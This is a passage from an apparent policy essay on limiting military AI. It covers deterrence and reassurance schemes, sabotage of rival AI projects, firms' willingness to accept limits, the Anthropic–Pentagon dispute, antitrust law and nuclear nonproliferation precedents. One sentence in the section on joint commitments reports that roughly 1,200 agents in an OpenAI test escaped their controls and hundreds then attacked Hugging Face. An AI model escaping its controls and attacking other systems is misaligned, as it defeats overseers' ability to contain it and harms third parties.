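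Finally, a state can offer reassurance and rewards, such as shared technology or openness about its plans. Mueller cites as a warning Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position would only get worse. But openness helps an attacker find targets, and leaving data centres exposed to reassure a rival conflicts with protecting them. Weapons that make punishment believable can also look like preparation for a first strike.

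Some measures avoid these conflicts. Spare capacity makes a programme harder to stop without threatening anyone, and better methods of tracing cyber attacks strengthen deterrence without adding offensive power. Mueller also advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" goes against this advice, since a Chinese leader who believed it would have more reason to stop the United States from winning. However, China may not want to attack. Mueller thinks it might prefer to let American firms make the discoveries, then steal the results and put them to use faster.

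Sarah Kreps proposes a different remedy in her own chapter of the volume. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and thinks the period before it arrives is the most dangerous, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. A faster race would shorten that period. If governments could also see test results, computing power and other signs of progress, they would be less likely to assume the worst. Once AGI arrived, she thinks it could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction, and so avoid escalating by mistake.

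This argument depends mostly on transparency. A slow race with the same openness would also reduce uncertainty, and Kreps concedes that a state might gain by staying secret while its rival opened up. She also cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as products of nuclear uncertainty, but they came after the bomb had arrived, so the arrival of a technology need not end uncertainty about how rivals will use it.

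If Fearon is right about how states preserve deterrence, a faster race also gives them less time to do it, because new submarines, hidden launchers and isolated command networks take years to build. He accepts that a shorter path to AGI could make panicked responses more likely. A faster race would be more stable only if trust and defences could keep up, and Kreps gives little reason to expect that.

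### How a leader could show that it will not overrun others

A leading state could try to make an attack on its AI programme seem unnecessary. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a use they call "trampling". Their proposal would let the United States develop such AI and restrict only how the country used it.

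Promises are weak evidence of a government's intentions, because an aggressive government would make them too. Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI makes this problem worse. A promise that binds a country today may mean little once AI has made that country far stronger, and a government sincere today may change its mind or lose an election. They therefore look for promises that a government would lose something by breaking, and distinguish four kinds of loss.

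| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Damage to its reputation after a public promise | Dominance may be worth more than reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI obey the promised rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | An aggressive state would pay this too |
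| Reducible cost | Now, with repayment if it keeps its word | Assets that a third party holds | The sum might have to be enormous |

In the model, an aggressive state with tied hands keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 and the state would lose only 10 from a ruined reputation, it breaks the promise. Sunk and instalment costs do not hold it to the promise either, because once it can dominate, it has borne or will bear them whatever it chooses.

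Reassurance is more likely to prevent war if the rival is unsure of the danger. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 10 units of harm and being overrun would do it 100. The rival would then prefer war if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of being overrun. It might see a 50 per cent chance that AI could give anyone the power to overrun it, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, so war is tempting. If American reassurance cut the last figure to 30 per cent, the total would fall to 7.5 per cent and the rival would wait. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why imperfect reassurance can be enough. If the rival became certain that AI could provide this power and that the United States would get it first, the same reassurance would no longer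 be enough, because Washington would have to bring the last figure below 10 per cent.

Patell and Guest recommend starting with a combination of modest steps. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, let more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes that use AI, and require consultation with Congress before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter, because one earlier bill on war powers covered combat operations lasting more than a week, a threshold that might exclude a very fast attack with AI.

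Stronger guarantees are much further from current policy. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or equip military data centres with a switch that cuts their power if the United States strikes first. All of these measures need a reliable system for telling who attacked whom, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today, and do not claim that it should.

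Patell and Guest answer two general objections. The first is that companies, not the government, are building the most capable AI. They reply that the government already buys AI from these companies and may grow closer to them, and that rivals may not distinguish between the government and the companies anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, drew conclusions about American state power from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The second objection is that reassurance is a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would gain by avoiding a very damaging war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

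The reply about concessions is convincing if the rival acts from fear, but less so if it wants to expand and would take American restraint as an opportunity. The reply about companies also creates a new difficulty. If Beijing sees no difference between the government and the firms, a reckless statement from one firm could undo careful diplomacy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Unlike Patell and Guest, who rely on reassurance, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, rivals would respond with preventive sabotage to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. This could range from covert cyber attacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this threat already exists, because AI projects are fairly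 easy to disrupt, and that governments should make it more stable.

The idea resembles the ABM Treaty in that each state would leave something it values exposed, so that the other need not fear a sudden bid for dominance. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before any attack, based on a judgement about what the rival was about to achieve. Governments could easily misjudge this, and a state that waited for proof might act only after the rival had copied the finished model elsewhere.

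Supporters can answer that a state need not know exactly when its rival will succeed, and that spies and satellites would notice a very large project. That is plausible for a project on the scale of a major data centre, but less so for better algorithms or a final advance that uses existing computers.

Green and Long's work suggests that covert sabotage is also hard to use as a threat, because it often depends on a flaw that the victim could repair if it knew about it. A state that reveals its method may lose it, but a secret method can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists. Missile strikes are easier to threaten openly, but they are far more likely to start a war, which makes the threat less believable.

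Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough for the scheme to work. Its AI industry is large, has a lot of duplication and is mostly owned by private firms, which would have to agree to remain exposed. Sabotage that delayed an American project by only a few months might provoke Washington without reassuring Beijing. The threat of sabotage also restrains the leader more than the follower, which gives the leader a strong incentive to escape it by protecting its data centres.

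The strongest defence of deterrence by sabotage is that the alternatives may be worse. Hendrycks and Khoja argued in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If so, fear of sabotage is safer than an open race. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility that states could deliberately build trust. Fearon's argument goes further, implying that no state needs to risk a war to stop its rival from leading if AI cannot overturn nuclear deterrence. The case for sabotage is therefore strongest if superintelligence would give its owner decisive power and rivals could detect its development in time to stop it.

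### When restraint helps and when it invites attack

Partial restraint is likely to strengthen deterrence under these conditions:

- The rival acts mainly from fear. A state bent on conquest will not become peaceful because its victim is less threatening.
- The limit removes a threat to the rival's survival or its ability to retaliate, and leaves the restrained state's own retaliation intact.
- The rival can see the restraint, or would believe in it because breaking it would mostly hurt the cheat.
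- The restrained state could respond to cheating before it changed the military balance, since slow discovery makes cheating pay.

A limit that fails these tests can make war more likely. If Taiwan gave up AI-guided drones while China kept its missiles and landing ships, an invasion would become easier, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons to deter one. A nuclear state with few, exposed missiles would take a similar risk if it promised to wait for human approval before launching but could not protect its leaders from a first strike. A leader in AI could invite sabotage if it left its data centres exposed to show goodwill before it could reliably trace an attack. And if a country's weapons fired only after their software confirmed an enemy attack, the enemy would have a reason to learn how to fool the software.

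## Would leading firms take part?

Even if governments judged a limit safe, they would need the companies that build military AI to carry it out. Vaynman and Volpe expect leading firms to join their cartel for commercial reasons. That is plausible where a government is the customer and writes the rules into its contracts. It is much less plausible that firms could impose limits on their own, because in 2026 the Pentagon shut out a company that tried.

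### Why firms accept rules they dislike

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe draw three motives from earlier regimes but cite no sources for the details of those cases.

One reason a firm might take part is to charge a higher price. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies wood from responsibly managed forests. According to Vaynman and Volpe, certified wood sells for more, and major retailers demand the certificate from their suppliers. A firm may therefore need the certificate to keep a customer even if it earns nothing extra. Both the higher price and the retailers' demand depend on buyers who care how the wood was produced. The buyer of military AI is usually a government, so a premium would exist only if that government wanted recognisable weapons and paid extra for them. The premium might also be too small to cover the firm's costs. On a $200 million contract,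 a 10 per cent premium would bring in $20 million, and a firm that spent more than that on separate chips, isolated networks and audits would lose money by taking part.

Companies also join because staying out would cost them more. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American manufacturers stood to lose exports if the United States did not ratify. Vaynman and Volpe cite a potential loss of $600 million a year. The industry produced that estimate while urging the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997, so it may be too high.

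The chemical case is the closest to AI, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covered civilian industry and sent inspectors to commercial plants. But AI lacks two things that made the convention work. The convention restricted trade with outsiders and had enough members to make exclusion expensive, whereas no AI agreement restricts such trade. Chemical firms also had little to give up, because the US government had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, while AI companies would accept limits on something they hope to sell. Vaynman and Volpe reply that governments will probably pursue international rules whatever the industry wants, so firms do better to help write them. The threat of such rules is weak for American firms while their own government promises to block anything that would "control or stifle" AI.

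Finally, governments can supply enforcement that companies could not afford. The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, aims to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies out of the trade. Customs services check certificates for rough diamonds at the border, and Vaynman and Volpe count 86 countries that share information through the process. Border checks also suit AI chips and crewless ships, which are physical goods, but not models, which anyone can send abroad as files.

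Another weakness of the Kimberley Process is that it defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, so the governments that run it have in effect exempted abuses by their own forces. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to start the scheme, left in 2011, partly over diamonds from Zimbabwean fields where soldiers had killed miners. Governments in an AI cartel would have a similar conflict of interest, because they would be enforcing rules on weapons that they were also buying.

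In each case the pressure came from outside the industry, through retailers, a treaty or customs officers. So whether AI firms would join depends heavily on what their governments want.

### Commercial firms with military customers

AI companies increasingly want military work. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, calls the trend "patriotic tech". Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all sought contracts with the Pentagon and allied defence ministries and presented themselves as supporting American aims. By some estimates, venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

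In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI had already removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

This trend has mixed effects on the cartel. A firm that depends on military contracts is easier for a government to steer, so the Pentagon could insist on watermarks or special hardware. But much of the appeal of commercial AI is the saving from serving both civilian and military markets with one model. A firm that had to maintain a separate military version would lose some of that saving and have reason to lobby against the rule.

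Bego also expects closer ties between technology firms and armed forces to increase distrust between countries. Bego calls the paper's conclusions speculative, but this one is directly relevant to Vaynman and Volpe's idea that companies could be members in their own right. If Beijing regards American AI firms as an extension of the Pentagon, it will see a cartel of states and companies as a group in which Washington has several seats.

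### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence of what happens when a firm limits military use comes from Anthropic. The Pentagon began using its Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but continued to prohibit two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, then met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, but Anthropic refused.

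The government went well beyond choosing another supplier. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. That label had historically applied to foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, and it required military contractors to cut ties with the company. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

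Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in California, thought the proposal was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

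Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second law covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court also disagreed with Lin about the motive, and found that Hegseth made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two incidents helped to persuade the majority. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like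 the first, required malicious intent.

The dispute was still unresolved on 20 November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government had opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

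Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two prohibitions the court described. The same article cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

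Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Yet when it listed its shares on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. A leading commercial firm can evidently afford to refuse a military customer, but a start-up that sells only to armed forces probably could not. Anthropic also had some support from the rest of the industry, through TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

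The dispute does not show that the Pentagon would reject the cartel's rules. Anthropic wanted to restrict what the Pentagon did with AI, whereas a watermark in a missile's software would not affect the choice of targets. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to the cartel too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* interprets the ruling as covering suppliers who might deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary. A firm might fit that description if it added an audit checkpoint, or a chip that ran only approved software, without the Pentagon's consent.

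If the ruling stands, American firms will be able to follow the cartel's rules only when Washington wants them to. Chinese firms are unlikely to have more freedom to refuse their own armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe may be right that companies matter as much as states in deciding how AI is used, but companies have much less power to refuse its use in weapons.

### What firms have offered to do together

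Competition also limits what a firm will promise alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

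The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei. Within a week, Anthropic had dropped a limit that might have helped its competitors and lost a government customer by keeping two others. One explanation is that Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by pausing, while the Pentagon contract was small enough to do without. If so, firms will find it easier to give up particular military uses than to slow down, which favours selective limits over broad ones.

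Amodei later asked for a joint commitment. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's.
- The companies would coordinate the pace of development.
- Governments would cooperate globally.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives his two main reasons: AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and in July about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test had escaped their controls, and hundreds of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call the same day. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, although each endorsed his own variation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow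 down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

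Amodei's proposal concerns how fast companies develop models, and the accord concerns how they supervise themselves. Neither limits military use. Firms have been more willing to act together on the safety of their own models than on weapons, where Anthropic defended its terms while a competitor signed with the Pentagon.

Vaynman and Volpe think an AI regime could develop as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did. That group, whose members coordinate rules for nuclear exports, began with commercial aims and took on security later. Evaluators inside companies would shorten the time a firm could keep a new model secret, and Fudenberg and Koh found that shorter secrecy can make joint restraint easier to sustain. But these evaluators would see only how a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trained a model, not what an army did with it afterwards.

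### What competition law allows

Agreements between competitors can be illegal even if their aim is safety. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

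Earlier cases suggest that this risk is real. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the introduction of those controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by the National Society of Professional Engineers that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures. It held that a trade body could not justify suppressing competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Supporters of an AI slowdown also argue that competition makes the product unsafe, so they would have to show that their case is different.

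The law is less strict about shared research and technical standards. The table shows roughly how the law would apply to the kinds of cooperation firms might undertake.

| What firms do together | Legal risk | Cover available |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical warnings about attacks | Low | Official guidance on cybersecurity from 2014 offers a model |
| Carry out safety research or write a standard | Usually low, unless they use it to shut out competitors | The National Cooperative Research and Production Act |
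| Slow development or delay releases | High | None that clearly applies |
| Refuse to supply those who ignore the rules | High, because it may be an illegal boycott | Governments can impose export controls themselves |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act tells courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, but does not make such research immune from antitrust law. Firms that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement face single rather than triple damages. Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial for a slowdown. The 2014 guidance is also narrow. It covers information such as the signatures of known attacks, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that it may not settle questions about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Firms can ask the Justice Department to review a specific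 plan before they carry it out.

Amodei asked for a waiver so that leading developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A July 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Schiff is narrower. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), its exemption would cover the sharing of threat information, which is already the safest kind of cooperation.

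Officials from both parties doubt that firms need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for work on safety and has offered to meet any leading developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, says the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". That is true of a faulty product, which a company can fix by itself, but it does not address the problem behind Anthropic's February change, which is that a firm that slows down alone may fall behind.

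The cartel's marking rules would face less legal trouble than a slowdown, because a mark is a technical standard and would not restrict how many weapons or models anyone made. If the Pentagon required the mark in its contracts, each supplier would be meeting a customer's requirement and would not have to agree on anything with the others. Stricter treatment of non-members would be harder, because companies that jointly refused to supply outsiders could face a boycott claim. Governments would therefore have to make that decision. Firms that sell in Europe would also have to satisfy the European Union's competition rules.

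### Safety or protection from competitors

Critics suspect that the leading firms want rules to protect their own position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies share the worry.

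The charge has a sound economic basis, because many regulatory costs do not depend on a firm's size. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $50 million. In military AI, the heavier burden would fall on the defence start-ups now raising billions from investors. A joint slowdown could also protect the leaders if it stopped challengers from catching up.

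A rule can still be good if the firms supporting it are acting out of self-interest. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their exports, and the treaty helped get rid of chemical weapons. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would also be an odd way to protect their lead, since everyone else could use the time to catch up. And Anthropic committed to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors or for an exemption, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep anyone out.

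The details of a proposal would therefore be more informative than its supporters' motives. Governments could apply the strictest rules only to the largest developers, write the standards themselves, and pay for small suppliers' audits and special hardware. Those payments would also be a form of the state support that Vaynman and Volpe expect to attract firms. If the leading companies still supported the rules on those terms, the charge that they want regulation to keep out competitors would be much weaker, but it would be much harder to dismiss if they insisted on setting the standards themselves or applying the same costs to every start-up.

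## Could a small group of powers make the rules hold?

If companies will follow limits on military AI only when their governments insist, governments would have to enforce the cartel's rules, including on countries that didn't help write them. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to do something similar with nuclear weapons while preparing to fight each other. That cooperation, which Vaynman studied with Coe ten years before she and Volpe proposed an AI cartel, is the closest precedent for their idea.

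### How two enemies policed the bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. As *The Nuclear Club* describes, it set 1 January 1967 as the cutoff for recognised nuclear powers, which limited them to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other signatory gave up the bomb in return for a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards eliminating their own arsenals.

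Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty had to be both a grand bargain that most countries wanted, as some scholars see it, and a cartel that the superpowers imposed, as others do. Most states were willing to give up the bomb if others did too, but a few wanted it whatever anyone else did. If nobody stopped those few, other states would have less reason to hold back. The superpowers therefore had to coerce the holdouts, and they could manage this only because most states complied willingly.

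Suppose stopping one holdout takes 2 units of effort, and a world with few nuclear powers is worth 20 units of effort to each superpower. A superpower acting alone would stop up to ten holdouts, and two sharing the effort would stop up to twenty. But if its rival protects the holdouts, and stopping each one takes 5 units, a superpower would stop only four. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the superpowers had to work together and why the bargain had to satisfy nearly everyone else.

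The two governments reached their understanding in private and sometimes disguised it, which is partly why Coe and Vaynman call it collusion. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller 2019) describes how, in the 1950s, before they wanted such an understanding, both began sharing nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed course because allies with nuclear weapons became harder to control. Afterwards both pressed other states to accept the treaty and withheld support from those that wanted the bomb. In 1977, for example, the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Western pressure stopped the test, although South Africa went on to build bombs in secret.

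Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for their theory's predictions. The theory implies that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier researchers had doubted.

### What historians dispute

Four scholars reviewed the theory in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). The historian Leopoldo Nuti raises the sharpest objection, doubting that the superpowers cooperated because of troublesome allies. He thinks they did so because each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow was determined to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one could lead to a third world war.

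The superpowers also failed to enforce the rules when other interests mattered more. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, because West Germany had already joined the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help. Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asks how the theory explains earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, in 1957. If the superpowers were already working together then, unruly allies cannot fully explain their cooperation.

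These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. On Nuti's account, Washington and Beijing would cooperate once both felt equally exposed, but Trump believes the United States is one to two years ahead. On Coe and Vaynman's account, they would cooperate once AI had made their own partners harder to control, but there is little sign of that yet. In the nuclear case, full cooperation came only after both sides had spent years spreading the technology. The United States still seems to be spreading AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to models.

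### Why suppliers had to stop competing

The treaty did not stop exporters from competing for customers. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that this competition was one of the main ways nuclear weapons spread. She identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that yield material for bombs. When several countries compete for a sale, the buyer can demand a lower price, better technology and looser safeguards.

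India skilfully used competition between suppliers to obtain nuclear technology. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor, the head of India's nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later made sure the Americans knew what the Soviet Union was offering. They also told Britain that other governments were interested, and Britain supplied the design for India's first reactor. Canada provided a larger reactor, and an American firm contributed to a reprocessing plant. India needed both the Canadian reactor and the American reprocessing technology to produce the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

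The United States and the Soviet Union responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Its members agreed not to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and to require inspections of what they did sell. France and West Germany joined reluctantly, after pressure from both superpowers. South Korea soon felt the effect. It had ordered a reprocessing plant from France and wanted reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation, Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

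Gheorghe counts seven new nuclear states up to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014, a period in which South Africa also gave up its weapons. The decline fits her theory, but the early figure includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which built their bombs before there was a nuclear market. Without them, the rate falls only from one new nuclear state every six years up to 1974 to one every eight years from 1975 to 1990. The South Korean case is better evidence, because the documents show governments blocking particular sales. The group had less power over suppliers outside it, such as Pakistan, whose enrichment technology reached both North Korea and Iran.

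Gheorghe thinks such a cartel works best under one dominant power, less well under two and worst under several. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, likewise find that efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons grew stronger after the Cold War, when holdouts could no longer exploit the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. Vaynman and Volpe reject a system run by one power and propose instead that several states and companies act together, which under Gheorghe's theory is the hardest arrangement to maintain.

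### How the cooperation weakened

By 2019, Gheorghe saw the Nuclear Suppliers Group weakening. The United States and Russia wanted to admit India, while China favoured Pakistan and was selling it nuclear technology against the group's rules. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, describes a further decline in cooperation. Russia bought weapons from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine, and now opposes pressure on their nuclear programmes. China has increasingly resisted sanctions on North Korea since 2018. The United States also damaged cooperation by abandoning the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Russia had helped to negotiate, and by bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

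Leaders are also tempted to make exceptions for their allies. Chevreuil (2026) reports that debate about letting American allies build nuclear weapons resumed under the second Trump administration, partly because the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby had discussed the idea before taking office. Once in office, he said the United States would "strenuously oppose" it. Dalton (2026) recalls that William Foster, an American arms control official, responded to such proposals during the Cold War by saying that Washington could not control the spread of nuclear weapons as selectively as it might like. An AI cartel would face the same temptation whenever an ally wanted weapons that did not meet the cartel's standards.

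The Quincy Institute still thinks cooperation serves all three powers, and points out that many past agreements came at times of high tension. Hostility need not prevent cooperation, but a government's interests can change quickly. Once Russia needed North Korean weapons, it had a reason to protect North Korea. A member of an AI cartel could likewise gain a reason to protect a country that ignored the rules if the member was at war and needed that country's drones.

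### Chips are scarce but models are not

Nuclear suppliers could enforce their rules because they controlled something buyers needed and could not easily make. Advanced chips are similar in this respect, but trained models are not.

| Question | Enrichment and reprocessing | Advanced AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply it? | A limited number of states | A few firms in a few countries | Many developers, and anyone with a copy |
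| Can a buyer reproduce it? | Yes, but it takes years | Only with very specialised machines | Yes, almost at once |
| Can suppliers still sell civilian technology safely? | Mostly, by selling reactors without these plants | Not reliably, because the same chips have military uses | No, once the buyer has the model |

The United States has used this scarcity against China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Officials said China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces. The restrictions are a kind of one-sided arms control, since they limit a rival's capability without its consent and place no limits on America's own forces. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, they depend on the cooperation of other suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan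 manufactures most leading AI chips. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American pressure.

The chip controls have had mixed results as of late 2026. Chinese firms still have far less AI compute than American ones, though heavy American investment explains part of that gap. DeepSeek nonetheless trained a competitive model on chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the first limits. After Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, smugglers and cloud services offered other ways around them. The controls probably do least to limit drones and guided missiles, whose software can run on far fewer chips than it takes to train a frontier model.

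Washington has also struggled to keep to its own policy. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China, then allowed them again that summer in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200 on similar terms. Supporters argue that China would otherwise rely on its own chips, leaving the United States with less influence. American officials reasoned similarly in the 1950s, when they began selling nuclear technology because they could not stop others from doing so.

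The chip controls would make it hard to bring China into the cartel. If the United States relaxed them to win China's cooperation, China would gain computing power before it had shown that it would keep the rules. If the United States kept them, China would have little reason to help enforce an American system. And if Chinese firms such as Huawei began exporting good chips in large numbers, other countries could use offers from one supplier to get better terms from the other, as India once did with reactors.

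### What excluded states object to

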